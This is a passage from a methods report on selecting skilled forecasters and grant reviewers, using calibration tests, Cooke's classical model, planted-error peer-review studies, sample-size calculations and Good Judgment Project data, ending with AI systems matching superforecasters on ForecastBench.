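Merkle and colleagues replayed this procedure on the results of 146 people who had already taken the whole set. The denominator task alone, which takes two or three minutes, had a correlation above 0.5 with accuracy. Extending the testing from about 30 minutes to 60 raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.67, and longer testing added little. But the program chose nearly the same order for everyone, so most of the time saved came from knowing which tasks predict accuracy well for the time they take. A fixed 17-minute set reached 0.61 in the same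 pilot study and would take only 57 hours for all 200 applicants.

Before testing anyone, the funder could give every applicant the same short lesson in probability. In the Good Judgment Project, training modules improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The lesson would also reduce the advantage of applicants who have taken similar tests before.

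### How candidates change their minds

Questionnaires about thinking style add little. In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, those whom a questionnaire classed as "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one. In the Good Judgment Project, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest looking at behavior instead, for example by judging open-mindedness more by how often people revise their forecasts than by whether they call themselves open-minded.

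The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Large swings can be a sign that someone overreacts to news. Suppose an applicant puts a plan's chance of success at 50%, moves to 80% after reading a favourable review and returns to 50% after a critical one. The applicant's uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) where p is the estimated chance of success, is 0.25 both before and after the reviews, so it has not fallen. But the squared movements add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. For someone who responds correctly to evidence, squared movements equal the fall in uncertainty on average over many questions. A single swing does not show overreaction, but squared movements that persistently exceed the fall in uncertainty do, and the funder can detect this without knowing any outcomes.

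Atanasov and Himmelstein used a version of the excess movement measure that counts the final outcome as the last movement. Forecasters with more excess movement on one half of their questions were less accurate on the other half, with a correlation of 0.30.

Part of the advantage of frequent updating comes from the tournament's rules. The organisers scored forecasters for every day that a question was open, and carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. People who revised often therefore spent fewer days with an outdated forecast. A grader who marks a plan only once gets no such benefit. The link between small revisions and accuracy is more likely to hold outside the tournament, because a large revision often means that the earlier forecast was far off.

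The funder could observe how applicants update their probabilities without waiting months for news. It could show them a plan in stages, first the abstract, then the pilot data, then a referee's report, and ask for a new probability each time.

Cognitive and knowledge tests matter most before the funder has any forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the measures into a single regression that drops any predictor that adds too little. Without accuracy records, the regression gave the most weight to closeness to the group's consensus, followed by confident first forecasts and frequent updating. It gave reasoning tests very little weight and dropped education, political knowledge, open-mindedness and self-rated expertise.

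### Coherence and written reasons

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of logic. An applicant who gives a plan a 60% chance of success and a 55% chance of failure is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. The funder can measure the error as the distance to the nearest coherent pair of answers. That pair is 52.5% and 47.5%, so the error is √(0.075² + 0.075²), or about 0.11. The funder can also ask for the chance that a plan's result will be reproduced and, some pages later, the chance that it will be reproduced and then lead to a product. The second probability can't be higher than the first if the answers are coherent.

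The correlations of 0.39 and 0.50 in the table come from short and long versions of one coherence test, in a study of 75 people who each forecast the same 11 events. With so few people and events, the true figures could be quite different. According to Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023), coherence might go with accuracy because some accurate judgements require combining information by the rules of probability, and because coherence can be a sign that someone knows the right answer. They also found that giving coherent people more weight sometimes makes a group's forecast worse. An applicant can easily be coherent without insight, for example by giving every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure.

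The funder can also assess the reasons candidates write for their forecasts. More accurate forecasters tended to write longer explanations, compare the case with similar ones and consider arguments on both sides. Those who wrote more about the future than the past tended to be less accurate. But the studies that found this measured what people wrote when nobody had told them what to include. An applicant who knows the criteria can now have a language model write a long, balanced explanation full of comparable cases, so the funder should collect reasons under supervision or ask for them in an interview.

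### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

None of the measures so far looks at how an applicant grades actual research plans. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to do this without an answer key, building on an idea from the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should give different grades to different cases and similar grades to the same case seen twice. Their index is

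index = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases.

In a simple version, discrimination is the variance of the judge's average grades for the different cases, and inconsistency is the average variance of repeated grades for the same case. (Discrimination here doesn't involve outcomes, unlike the discrimination that forms part of the Brier score.)

Suppose three applicants give each of four old plans, A to D, a grade out of 10, and grade them again a month later without seeing their first grades. Other teams eventually reproduced the results of A and B, but not those of C and D.

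| Applicant | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 8, 9 | 7, 6 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 9.67 | 0.50 | 19.3 |
| Omar | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 7, 6 | 8, 9 | 9.67 | 0.50 | 19.3 |
| Lena | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.3 |

Mina and Omar get the same excellent score, although Omar ranked the plans in exactly the wrong order. He might be rewarding ambition in a field where ambitious plans usually fail. Lena gets by far the lowest score, even though she gave the successful plans a higher average grade (5.5) than the failures (5.0). A judge who graded plans purely by word count would score even higher than Mina and Omar, because repeated grades would be identical and the index would be infinite.

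A low index is therefore more informative than a high one. Lena's grades vary more between her two readings of a plan than between plans, so a single grade from her is unreliable. The funder could average many of her grades or reject her. The funder has no reason to reject Omar until it compares his grades with the plans' outcomes.

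## Score candidates on questions with known answers

Mina and Omar graded old plans with equal consistency, and only checking the outcomes showed that Omar had ranked them backwards. In an examination, the funder makes the same comparison on more cases. It gives every candidate the same proxy questions, withholds the answers and scores their responses.

A proxy question is a seed question if the examiner already knows the answer and the candidate doesn't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, while the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

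### Where to find the questions

The funder wants to know who can predict whether an independent team will reproduce a plan's main result. The closest seed questions are replications that a laboratory has finished but not published. The funder could show candidates the original plan and ask for the probability that the result held up. To find such material, Cooke and colleagues suggest describing in detail the experiment that would settle the target question. That experiment is usually impractical, but describing it often brings to mind similar unpublished measurements. The funder will rarely find many, and the laboratories must agree to keep the results confidential until the examination is over.

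Past cases are more plentiful. The funder can take a plan from ten years ago, remove the names, the dates and anything written later, and hide the outcome. But outcomes exist mainly for plans that somebody funded. If earlier reviewers rejected most of the hopeless plans, a candidate who is good at spotting them gets little chance to show it.

When a judgement consists of finding errors, the examiner can plant errors in sound work. This produces as many questions as the funder needs, but it doesn't test whether a candidate can predict anything.

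### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a widely used test of this kind, the "classical model", in the 1980s. It uses experts' scores on seed questions to weight their answers in a combined estimate, and a funder can use the same scores to choose people. Analysts have applied the model to volcanic hazards, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) sets out the steps.

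Each question has a numerical answer, which candidates estimate by giving quantiles. The candidate thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below their 5% quantile. They also give a 50% and a 95% quantile, and some studies add 25% and 75%. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the candidate has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Suppose two candidates, Hana and Piet, answer ten questions, such as what percentage of participants dropped out of an unpublished trial. The true answers fall into their bands as follows.

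| Band | Expected number | Hana | Piet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Piet's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers, but they contained four. The model measures the mismatch with

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a band, p is the probability the candidate gave that band, and the sum runs over the bands. (Empty bands add nothing.) The result is 1.5 for Hana and 15.0 for Piet. If a candidate's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, this quantity would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the resulting p-value, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by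 luck. Hana scores 0.68 and Piet 0.002.

A candidate can do well on this score without knowing anything. Someone who gives absurdly wide ranges, with half the answers on each side of the middle estimate, scores 0.55 because ten questions are too few to show that the ranges are too wide. The model therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every candidate's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by a margin, often 10% at each end. The score is

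Σ p ln(p/g),

where g is the share of the extended interval that each band covers. Suppose that for the dropout question this interval runs from 0 to 100. Hana's quantiles are 20, 40 and 70, so her bands cover 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of it, and she scores 0.39. Piet's are 40, 50 and 60, and he scores 1.15.

The last step gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off and weights everyone else in proportion to the product of their two scores. If the scores on the dropout question are typical, Hana's product is 0.68 × 0.39 = 0.27 and Piet's is 0.002. Hana would get 99% of the weight without a cut-off, and gets all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. Information rarely differs by more than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy can differ by many orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't compensate for usually being wrong. The cut-off also makes the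 product a proper scoring rule in the long run, but there is no theoretical basis for choosing its value. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01, while others choose whatever value gives the best combined estimate, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Ten questions reveal only large differences. If two answers had fallen below Piet's ranges, two above, and three in each of the middle bands, he would have scored 0.10 and passed a cut-off of 0.05. He would have received 30% of the weight because his ranges were narrow. A well-calibrated person misses four or more answers in ten only 1.3% of the time. Part of this leniency comes from the chi-squared approximation, since an exact calculation gives 0.06 instead of 0.10. Nane and Cooke (2024) acknowledge in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that the approximation is poor for small numbers of questions.

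Cooke defends asking experts ten questions as a compromise that saves their time, because differences between experts are usually large. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

### When to use the Brier score instead

Cooke objects to ranking experts by the Brier score. In one of his examples, two forecasters each give the probability of rain on 1,000 days. Each uses ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, for 100 days apiece. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1 of the 100 days at each probability below 50%, and on 99 of the 100 at each probability above 50%.

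The second forecaster has the better Brier score, at 0.09 against 0.17. Cooke regards this as a defect in the rule and writes, "Woe unto anyone basing his decisions on expert 2's forecasts." His warning is fair if the user takes the numbers literally, as an engineer might when calculating the risk that a dam will fail. But the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, so a funder that wants to rank research plans would much prefer this person and could correct the stated probabilities as it did with Tomas's.

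The funder should therefore use the Brier score for its main questions, which ask for the probability that a result will be reproduced. The classical model is more useful where overseers estimate quantities, such as the cost of a project or the size of an effect. Scoring these estimates by their average error works badly, because a few extreme answers can dominate the average. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' errors appear to have very fat tails, and shows with simulated data that the average of samples from such distributions may never stabilize.

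### How well the scores hold up on new questions

Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 53 of Cooke's 58 studies when he tested both on the same seed questions he had used to set the weights. This is a weak test, since any method looks better on the data used to tune it. A stronger test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined estimate on the rest.

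Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights on 80% of each study's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split, which makes 45 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weights had a higher average product of statistical accuracy and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, although a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. In the earlier set of 33 studies, performance weights did better in 26. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights doubled the information score in that set, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range.

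The advantage was largest in studies where one expert got all the weight. In those studies, the product was about twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the others. This is encouraging for a funder that wants to pick individuals, but the choice of individual was unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. When Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time, seven experts each got all the weight in some splits and none in others. Their results support weighting by performance, but they don't show that any particular winner is the best expert.

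Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from the same 49 studies. They scored the combined estimates on the questions that had set the weights, so their results don't provide another test of performance weighting on new questions. Their findings about individual experts are more useful. Some experts consistently put their middle estimates closer to the truth than others did, but this ability correlated only weakly with statistical accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.25 in the expected direction). Among the experts with the smallest percentage errors in each study, the median statistical accuracy was just 0.02. Making good best guesses and giving honest ranges are largely separate skills, so the funder has to test for the one it needs.

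In the ice-sheet study, the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the true answer fell within an expert's distribution, and the choice of expert explained less than 2%. The second figure understates differences in skill, because the true answer's average position is the same for a well-calibrated expert as for an overconfident one whose misses fall equally on both sides. But because so much depends on the question, an unlucky draw could badly hurt a candidate's score if candidates answered different questions.

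### What the critics say

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights would still work well on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40.

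Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses of a coin produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The combined probability of the missing tail is then (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 32%. A removed head also gets 32%, so the weighted combination does worse than 50% on all ten tosses.

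Because of this bias, Clemen's result and Lin and Cheng's second result can't be taken as refutations. However, Colson and Cooke's alternative leaves only two questions for testing in a ten-question study, so each study's result is very noisy. Performance weighting also failed in some cases. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights looked better on the original questions but did worse on held-out ones, regardless of how many questions were used to set the weights.

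Other critics suspect that differences between experts are mostly noise, caused by fatigue, distraction or the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times for each study, which removes any lasting difference between experts. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

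Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and much of it measures success by the model's own scores. An analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues partly addresses the problem with scoring. Performance weights put the combined middle estimate closer to the truth than equal weights did in 74% of 75 million comparisons, although these reused the same questions many times. A larger problem is that analysts seldom learn the true answers to the questions they convened the experts for, so these studies show that skill carries over from some seed questions to others but don't show that it carries over to the target judgement.

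### Planting errors

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, tested its reviewers with planted errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. Two researchers counted how many of the major errors each reviewer had reported. Their counts agreed far more closely (intraclass correlation 0.91) than most of the quality grades that experts give to AI outputs.

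In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package. The workshop group found an average of 2.96 errors in the second paper and the self-taught group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for earlier performance. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error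 detection.

Reviewers differed from one another by more than training changed them. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same chance of spotting every error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. The Kuder-Richardson 21 formula then gives a reliability of about 0.55 for a nine-error test. The formula for averaging reviewers' scores also works for test items, and it shows that a test would need about 30 errors, spread over three or four papers, to reach 0.80. Some of this apparent consistency may reflect how hard each reviewer tried that day, so the funder should hold the test in more than one sitting.

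The *BMJ* trial counted only the planted errors that reviewers found, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored highest. The funder also needs to count false alarms, which means including some work that it knows to be sound.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), an AI system scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching. Dong and colleagues changed some of these scores by at least two points and asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each score. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct scores. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 34 points. Someone who disputed every score would get 0, because they would catch every error but also dispute every correct score.

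The experts caught larger errors more often, spotting 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A funder can therefore make a test harder or easier by changing the size of the errors. The funder also has to check that each planted error is really an error. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight of them, because the experts did not clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

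Planted errors test only for mistakes the examiner thought of. One of the videos contained an error that nobody had planted, which placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although the AI system had flagged it. The funder should ask specialists to look for errors already in the material, or it may penalise a candidate for finding one.

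### How many questions the funder needs

Suppose two candidates forecast the same set of replications, each with a true probability of success near 50%. One always forecasts the true probability, and the other is always off by 20 percentage points. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.2² = 0.04, half the gap between Ruth and Tomas. But luck matters much more than skill on any one question, where the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.20.

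The usual test for a real difference requires the gap to be at least 1.96 standard errors. The number of questions at which the true gap reaches that size is

n = (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / true gap)².

For a gap of 0.04 this gives (1.96 × 0.20 / 0.04)² = 96 questions. Halving the gap to 0.02 quadruples the number to 384. With 96 questions, a candidate whose true advantage is 0.04 comes out ahead 97.5% of the time, but the observed gap passes the significance test only about half the time. A 90% chance of passing would take about 263 questions.

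The funder is choosing 12 people at once, so it mainly needs scores that are reliable across the whole field, not a correct ranking of every pair. In this example, luck gives each candidate's score on one question a variance of half of 0.20², or 0.02. If we guess that candidates' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the reliability of an n-question test is 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.02/n).

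| Questions | Better candidate ahead, gap 0.04 | Better candidate ahead, gap 0.02 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 62% | 0.31 |
| 25 | 84% | 69% | 0.53 |
| 96 | 97.5% | 84% | 0.81 |
| 384 | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 0.95 |

Suppose a test would have a validity of 0.5 if it had no measurement error. With 10 questions, the typical appointee would be better than about 71% of applicants. That figure rises to 76% with 25 questions, 81% with 96 and 83% with 384, so most of the benefit comes from the first hundred questions.

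Even 96 questions would take each candidate 32 hours if each plan takes 20 minutes to read, or 3,200 hours in total for the 100 candidates who remain after screening. The funder could cut the total to about 1,540 hours by giving everyone 25 plans first, then giving the other 71 to only the best 30 candidates.

Asking several questions about one plan adds less information than asking the same number about different plans, because a surprise in one plan affects several answers. Suppose the funder asks eight questions about each of 12 plans, and candidates' errors on questions about the same plan correlate at 0.2. The 96 questions then provide only as much information as 96 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 40 independent ones.

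### Check that the questions are good

A good proxy question tests the same skill as the target judgement, provides the same kind of evidence, is about as difficult and has an answer that candidates can't look up. The funder can detect most failures to meet these criteria by comparing average scores under different conditions. For example, it can show candidates only the title of some plans and the full text of others, and include both published and unpublished results. The Brier scores below are invented and assume that half the plans succeeded.

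| Questions | Title only, unpublished | Full plan, unpublished | Full plan, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Wrong kind of evidence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Too hard | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Too easy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Searchable | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

In the second row, reading the plan makes no difference to the candidates' scores. The candidates are relying on what they already know about the topic, such as how often results in that field hold up, so the scores don't measure their ability to evaluate a plan. To measure that ability, the funder could choose plans from the same field with similar titles and different outcomes.

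Scores can't separate the candidates if the questions are too hard or too easy. Nobody beats the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time when the questions are too hard, and almost everyone gets close to zero when they are too easy. Dong and colleagues tested 24 measures of teaching quality on a separate set of videos and kept ten, after finding that nearly every video got top marks on several of them. The funder can run a similar pilot with a few experts who aren't applying. The questions should also be about as difficult as the target judgement, since a candidate who can tell excellent plans from terrible ones may be unable to choose between two good ones.

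In the last row, candidates do much better on published results because some of them found the answers with a search engine or a language model. Individual scores show this more clearly than the average, as a few candidates will be nearly perfect on published cases and ordinary on the rest. Removing names and changing titles isn't enough to stop candidates from finding the answers. Some *BMJ* reviewers discovered by searching that their test papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with them and looked harder for errors. The funder can supervise the test or count only the unpublished cases.

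Testing the wrong skill may not change the average scores, but it does change which candidates do well. Suppose the funder uses statistics questions as a proxy, and scores on them have a reliability of 0.8. The funder also has a few unpublished replications, and scores on those have a reliability of 0.3. If both sets measured the same skill, candidates' scores on them would correlate at about √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49. A correlation of 0.1 would suggest that the statistics questions mostly measure something else, however consistently they rank the candidates. With 100 candidates, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, which is small enough to tell 0.1 from 0.49.

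## Select superforecasters from a record of resolved forecasts

Someone already knows the answer to a seed question, so a determined candidate may find it. The questions in a forecasting tournament are all about events that haven't happened yet. Nobody can look up the answers, but the organiser has to wait for them.

### How the Good Judgment Project chose people

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, selected people this way on a large scale. It was one of several research teams in the tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The teams forecast the same world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd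 Prediction Systems*, describe the procedure:

1. The Project recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, email lists and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they took about two hours of tests and an hour of training.
2. It assigned them at random to forecast alone, forecast in teams or trade in a play-money market, where prices serve as probabilities.
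3. Each season lasted about nine months and produced between 85 and 147 resolved questions. Volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.
4. At the end of the season, the Project ranked people within each condition and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters. Most of them then worked in small elite teams.

Volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts earned a gift certificate, regardless of their accuracy. But the invitation depended on rank, so it gave them some of the same incentive to exaggerate as any contest with a few winners.

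The funder has only 200 applicants, so its top 2% would be four people. To fill 12 posts it must take the top 6%.

### Adjusting for timing and difficulty

Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so a plain average of their Brier scores would have favoured people who picked easy questions or waited until the answer was nearly obvious.

The Project dealt with late starts by scoring every day that a question was open. For the days before a person's first forecast, it filled in a typical score from other people in the same condition. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and other people average 0.16 over the first 80. A candidate who waits until day 81 and then scores 0.01 a day averages (80 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.13. Without the filled-in scores, the candidate would have averaged a nearly perfect 0.01. The Project treated skipped questions in the same way, so anyone who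 expected to do worse than the typical volunteer on a question gained by skipping it.

Researchers can allow for difficulty by standardising each score:

standardised score = (person's score − average score on the question) / standard deviation of scores on the question.

Suppose Aisha scores 0.06 on an easy question where the average is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Bruno scores 0.20 on a hard one where the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Lower scores are better, so Aisha has the better raw score. But her standardised score is +0.5 and Bruno's is −0.5, so Bruno did better relative to others who answered the same question.

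Item response theory, the family of models behind the adaptive test described earlier, estimates each person's skill by giving more weight to the questions that best separate strong forecasters from weak ones. The results so far don't clearly justify the extra complexity. In the Good Judgment Project's data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that these skill estimates were very stable between two halves of a person's questions, with a correlation of 0.89, but estimates from one half correlated at only 0.22 with standardised accuracy on the other. In a later IARPA tournament, simpler Brier-based scores predicted accuracy on new questions at least as well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.54 in two groups of forecasters, compared with 0.30 and 0.53 for the item response models.

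A funder that gives every candidate the same questions on the same day can use the plain Brier score.

### How far accuracy persists

A record of past forecasts is useful only if people who did well tend to do well again. In the Project's data, the strength of that tendency varies greatly depending on the comparison.

| Comparison | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of each person's questions | 515 | 0.75 |
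| Poll rankings, seasons 2 and 3 | 412 | 0.37 |
| Poll rankings, seasons 3 and 4 | 244 | 0.44 |
| Market earnings, seasons 2 and 3 | 237 | 0.25 |
| Market earnings, seasons 3 and 4 | 508 | 0.18 |

The higher figure is probably due to both halves coming from the same period. Someone with plenty of free time that year would do well in both, and so would someone who got lucky on a group of related events, since the split would put some of those events in each half. Comparing seasons removes most of these temporary advantages. Longer records can't explain the higher figure, because the random halves contained only about 21 questions each on average, while a season had over 100.

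The two calculations also used different people and different scores. All 515 people in the first row made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions, and the researchers standardised their scores. The season rankings used the filled-in scores for missing forecasts, so a person's rank depended partly on how much they took part.

The season comparisons also left out anyone who had become a superforecaster. By the formula for range restriction, removing the top 2% would lower a correlation of 0.75 only to about 0.73. The published figures don't show how much each of the other differences matters. The funder will seat its panel well after testing the candidates, so the figures of about 0.4 are the safer guide.

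Market earnings persisted least, as Atanasov and colleagues had expected, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses, whereas a single question can add only so much to an average Brier score. Yet the traders who reached the top 2% were as accurate as other new superforecasters once they all worked in the same elite teams. That comparison included only 21 superforecasters who came straight from the markets, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

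### Regression to the mean

People who finish at the top of a ranking are usually both skilled and lucky. They keep the skill, but they can't expect the same luck next time, so on average their scores move back towards the middle.

Suppose that forecasters average a Brier score of 0.15 over a season, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that scores follow a bell curve. The top 2% will average about 2.42 standard deviations better than the mean, for a score of 0.15 − 2.42 × 0.03 ≈ 0.077. Their expected advantage over the mean next season is this season's advantage of 0.073 multiplied by the correlation between seasons.

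| Correlation between seasons | Expected score next season | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.135 | 69% of forecasters |
| 0.40 | 0.121 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 0.096 | 97% |

With a correlation of 0.40 between seasons, 60% of the top forecasters' apparent advantage disappears the next season. The selection can still have worked, because the next season's scores also contain new luck. If people's skill stays constant, a correlation of 0.40 between seasons implies a correlation of √0.40 = 0.63 between a season's score and skill. The top 2% would then average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in skill, better than roughly 94% of forecasters. If skill or effort changes from year to year, the figure is lower.

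Luck matters most when excellent forecasters are rare. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers a tournament of about 100 events, scored so that more accurate forecasters will probably do better. Suppose 10 excellent forecasters and 990 ordinary ones enter. If each excellent forecaster's expected score is two standard deviations of luck better than an ordinary one's, they will beat any given ordinary forecaster 92% of the time. But an ordinary forecaster will still win the tournament about a third of the time, and ordinary forecasters will take about seven of the top ten places, because a few of the 990 will be extremely lucky.

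A second round removes most of the forecasters who reached the top ten by luck. If the organiser tests the ten again and keeps those who beat an ordinary forecaster's expected score by at least one standard deviation, about three of the excellent forecasters and one ordinary forecaster will remain. The funder should therefore hold back some questions for a final round and choose the panel mainly by the scores on those questions.

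### Skill, teams, training and effort

The Project's superforecasters became more accurate in later seasons instead of falling back towards the average, which is hard to explain by luck. But the Project had also put them in elite teams, where they could share information and challenge one another.

Teamwork doesn't seem to account for much of the superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters. In Season 4, one group of superforecasters worked in teams, while another traded independently in a market. The Project compared each group's combined forecasts with those of a crowd of ordinary forecasters, more than three times as large, using the same system. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the elite teams scored 0.078 and the ordinary teams 0.102, an advantage of 23%. The elite market scored 0.087 and the ordinary market 0.108, an advantage of 20%. Most of the elite traders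 had earned their status in a market the season before, so few had recently worked in an elite team.

Experience may explain more of the superforecasters' advantage. They had competed for at least one season and chosen to continue, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that year. A funder that compares veterans with newcomers will overestimate how much its selection has helped.

The elite teams' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination, where they scored 0.22 against 0.185 for the ordinary teams. The two groups were about equally well calibrated. This is encouraging, since discrimination is the part of accuracy that the funder can't supply itself. Atanasov and colleagues also found that the average forecast of just two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, was more accurate than that of the whole ordinary crowd.

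*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists new forms of training among the reasons the Project beat the simple average of the crowd. Volunteers took the training before they began, so it doesn't explain well why a few did much better than the rest. In a later tournament, where training was optional, people who completed it forecast more accurately (a correlation of 0.21). Additional experiments suggested that this was mostly because the training improved accuracy, and less because better forecasters chose to take it.

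Effort played a part, as time spent deliberating on the platform correlated at 0.30 with accuracy. The accuracy of a person's last forecast on each question was also more stable across questions (0.83) than the accuracy of their first (0.68), which Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest may reflect how diligently people update. The funder's graders will mark each plan only once, so the funder should score only first forecasts. Otherwise it will partly be selecting people for their willingness to follow the news.

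### Getting results sooner

In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, published in *Management Science* in 2025, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) present a new scoring method to shorten the nine-month wait before appointing anyone. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* mentions another shortcut, which is to score forecasts by their distance from other people's before the outcomes are known.

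The funder can also save time by dropping the weakest candidates early. A quarter of the Project's questions closed within about 40 days and three-quarters within 153 days. If the funder opened 100 similar questions on the same day, it would have about 25 outcomes after six weeks, enough to make the first cuts.

But early outcomes can be misleading. A question about whether something will happen by December closes early only if it happens. After six weeks, all such questions that have closed will have the answer "yes", and the leaders will be the candidates who say "yes" most readily. In the funder's case, an abandoned plan counts as a failure, so the earliest outcomes would favour pessimists. The funder can avoid this by basing early eliminations only on questions that close on a set date whatever the answer, such as whether a trial that reports in May will find an effect.

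### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some tests, so a tournament organiser can no longer assume, as the Project could, that volunteers' forecasts reflect human judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. In Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters still led by 70.6% to 67.9% on an index equal to one minus the square root of the Brier score. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from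 superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

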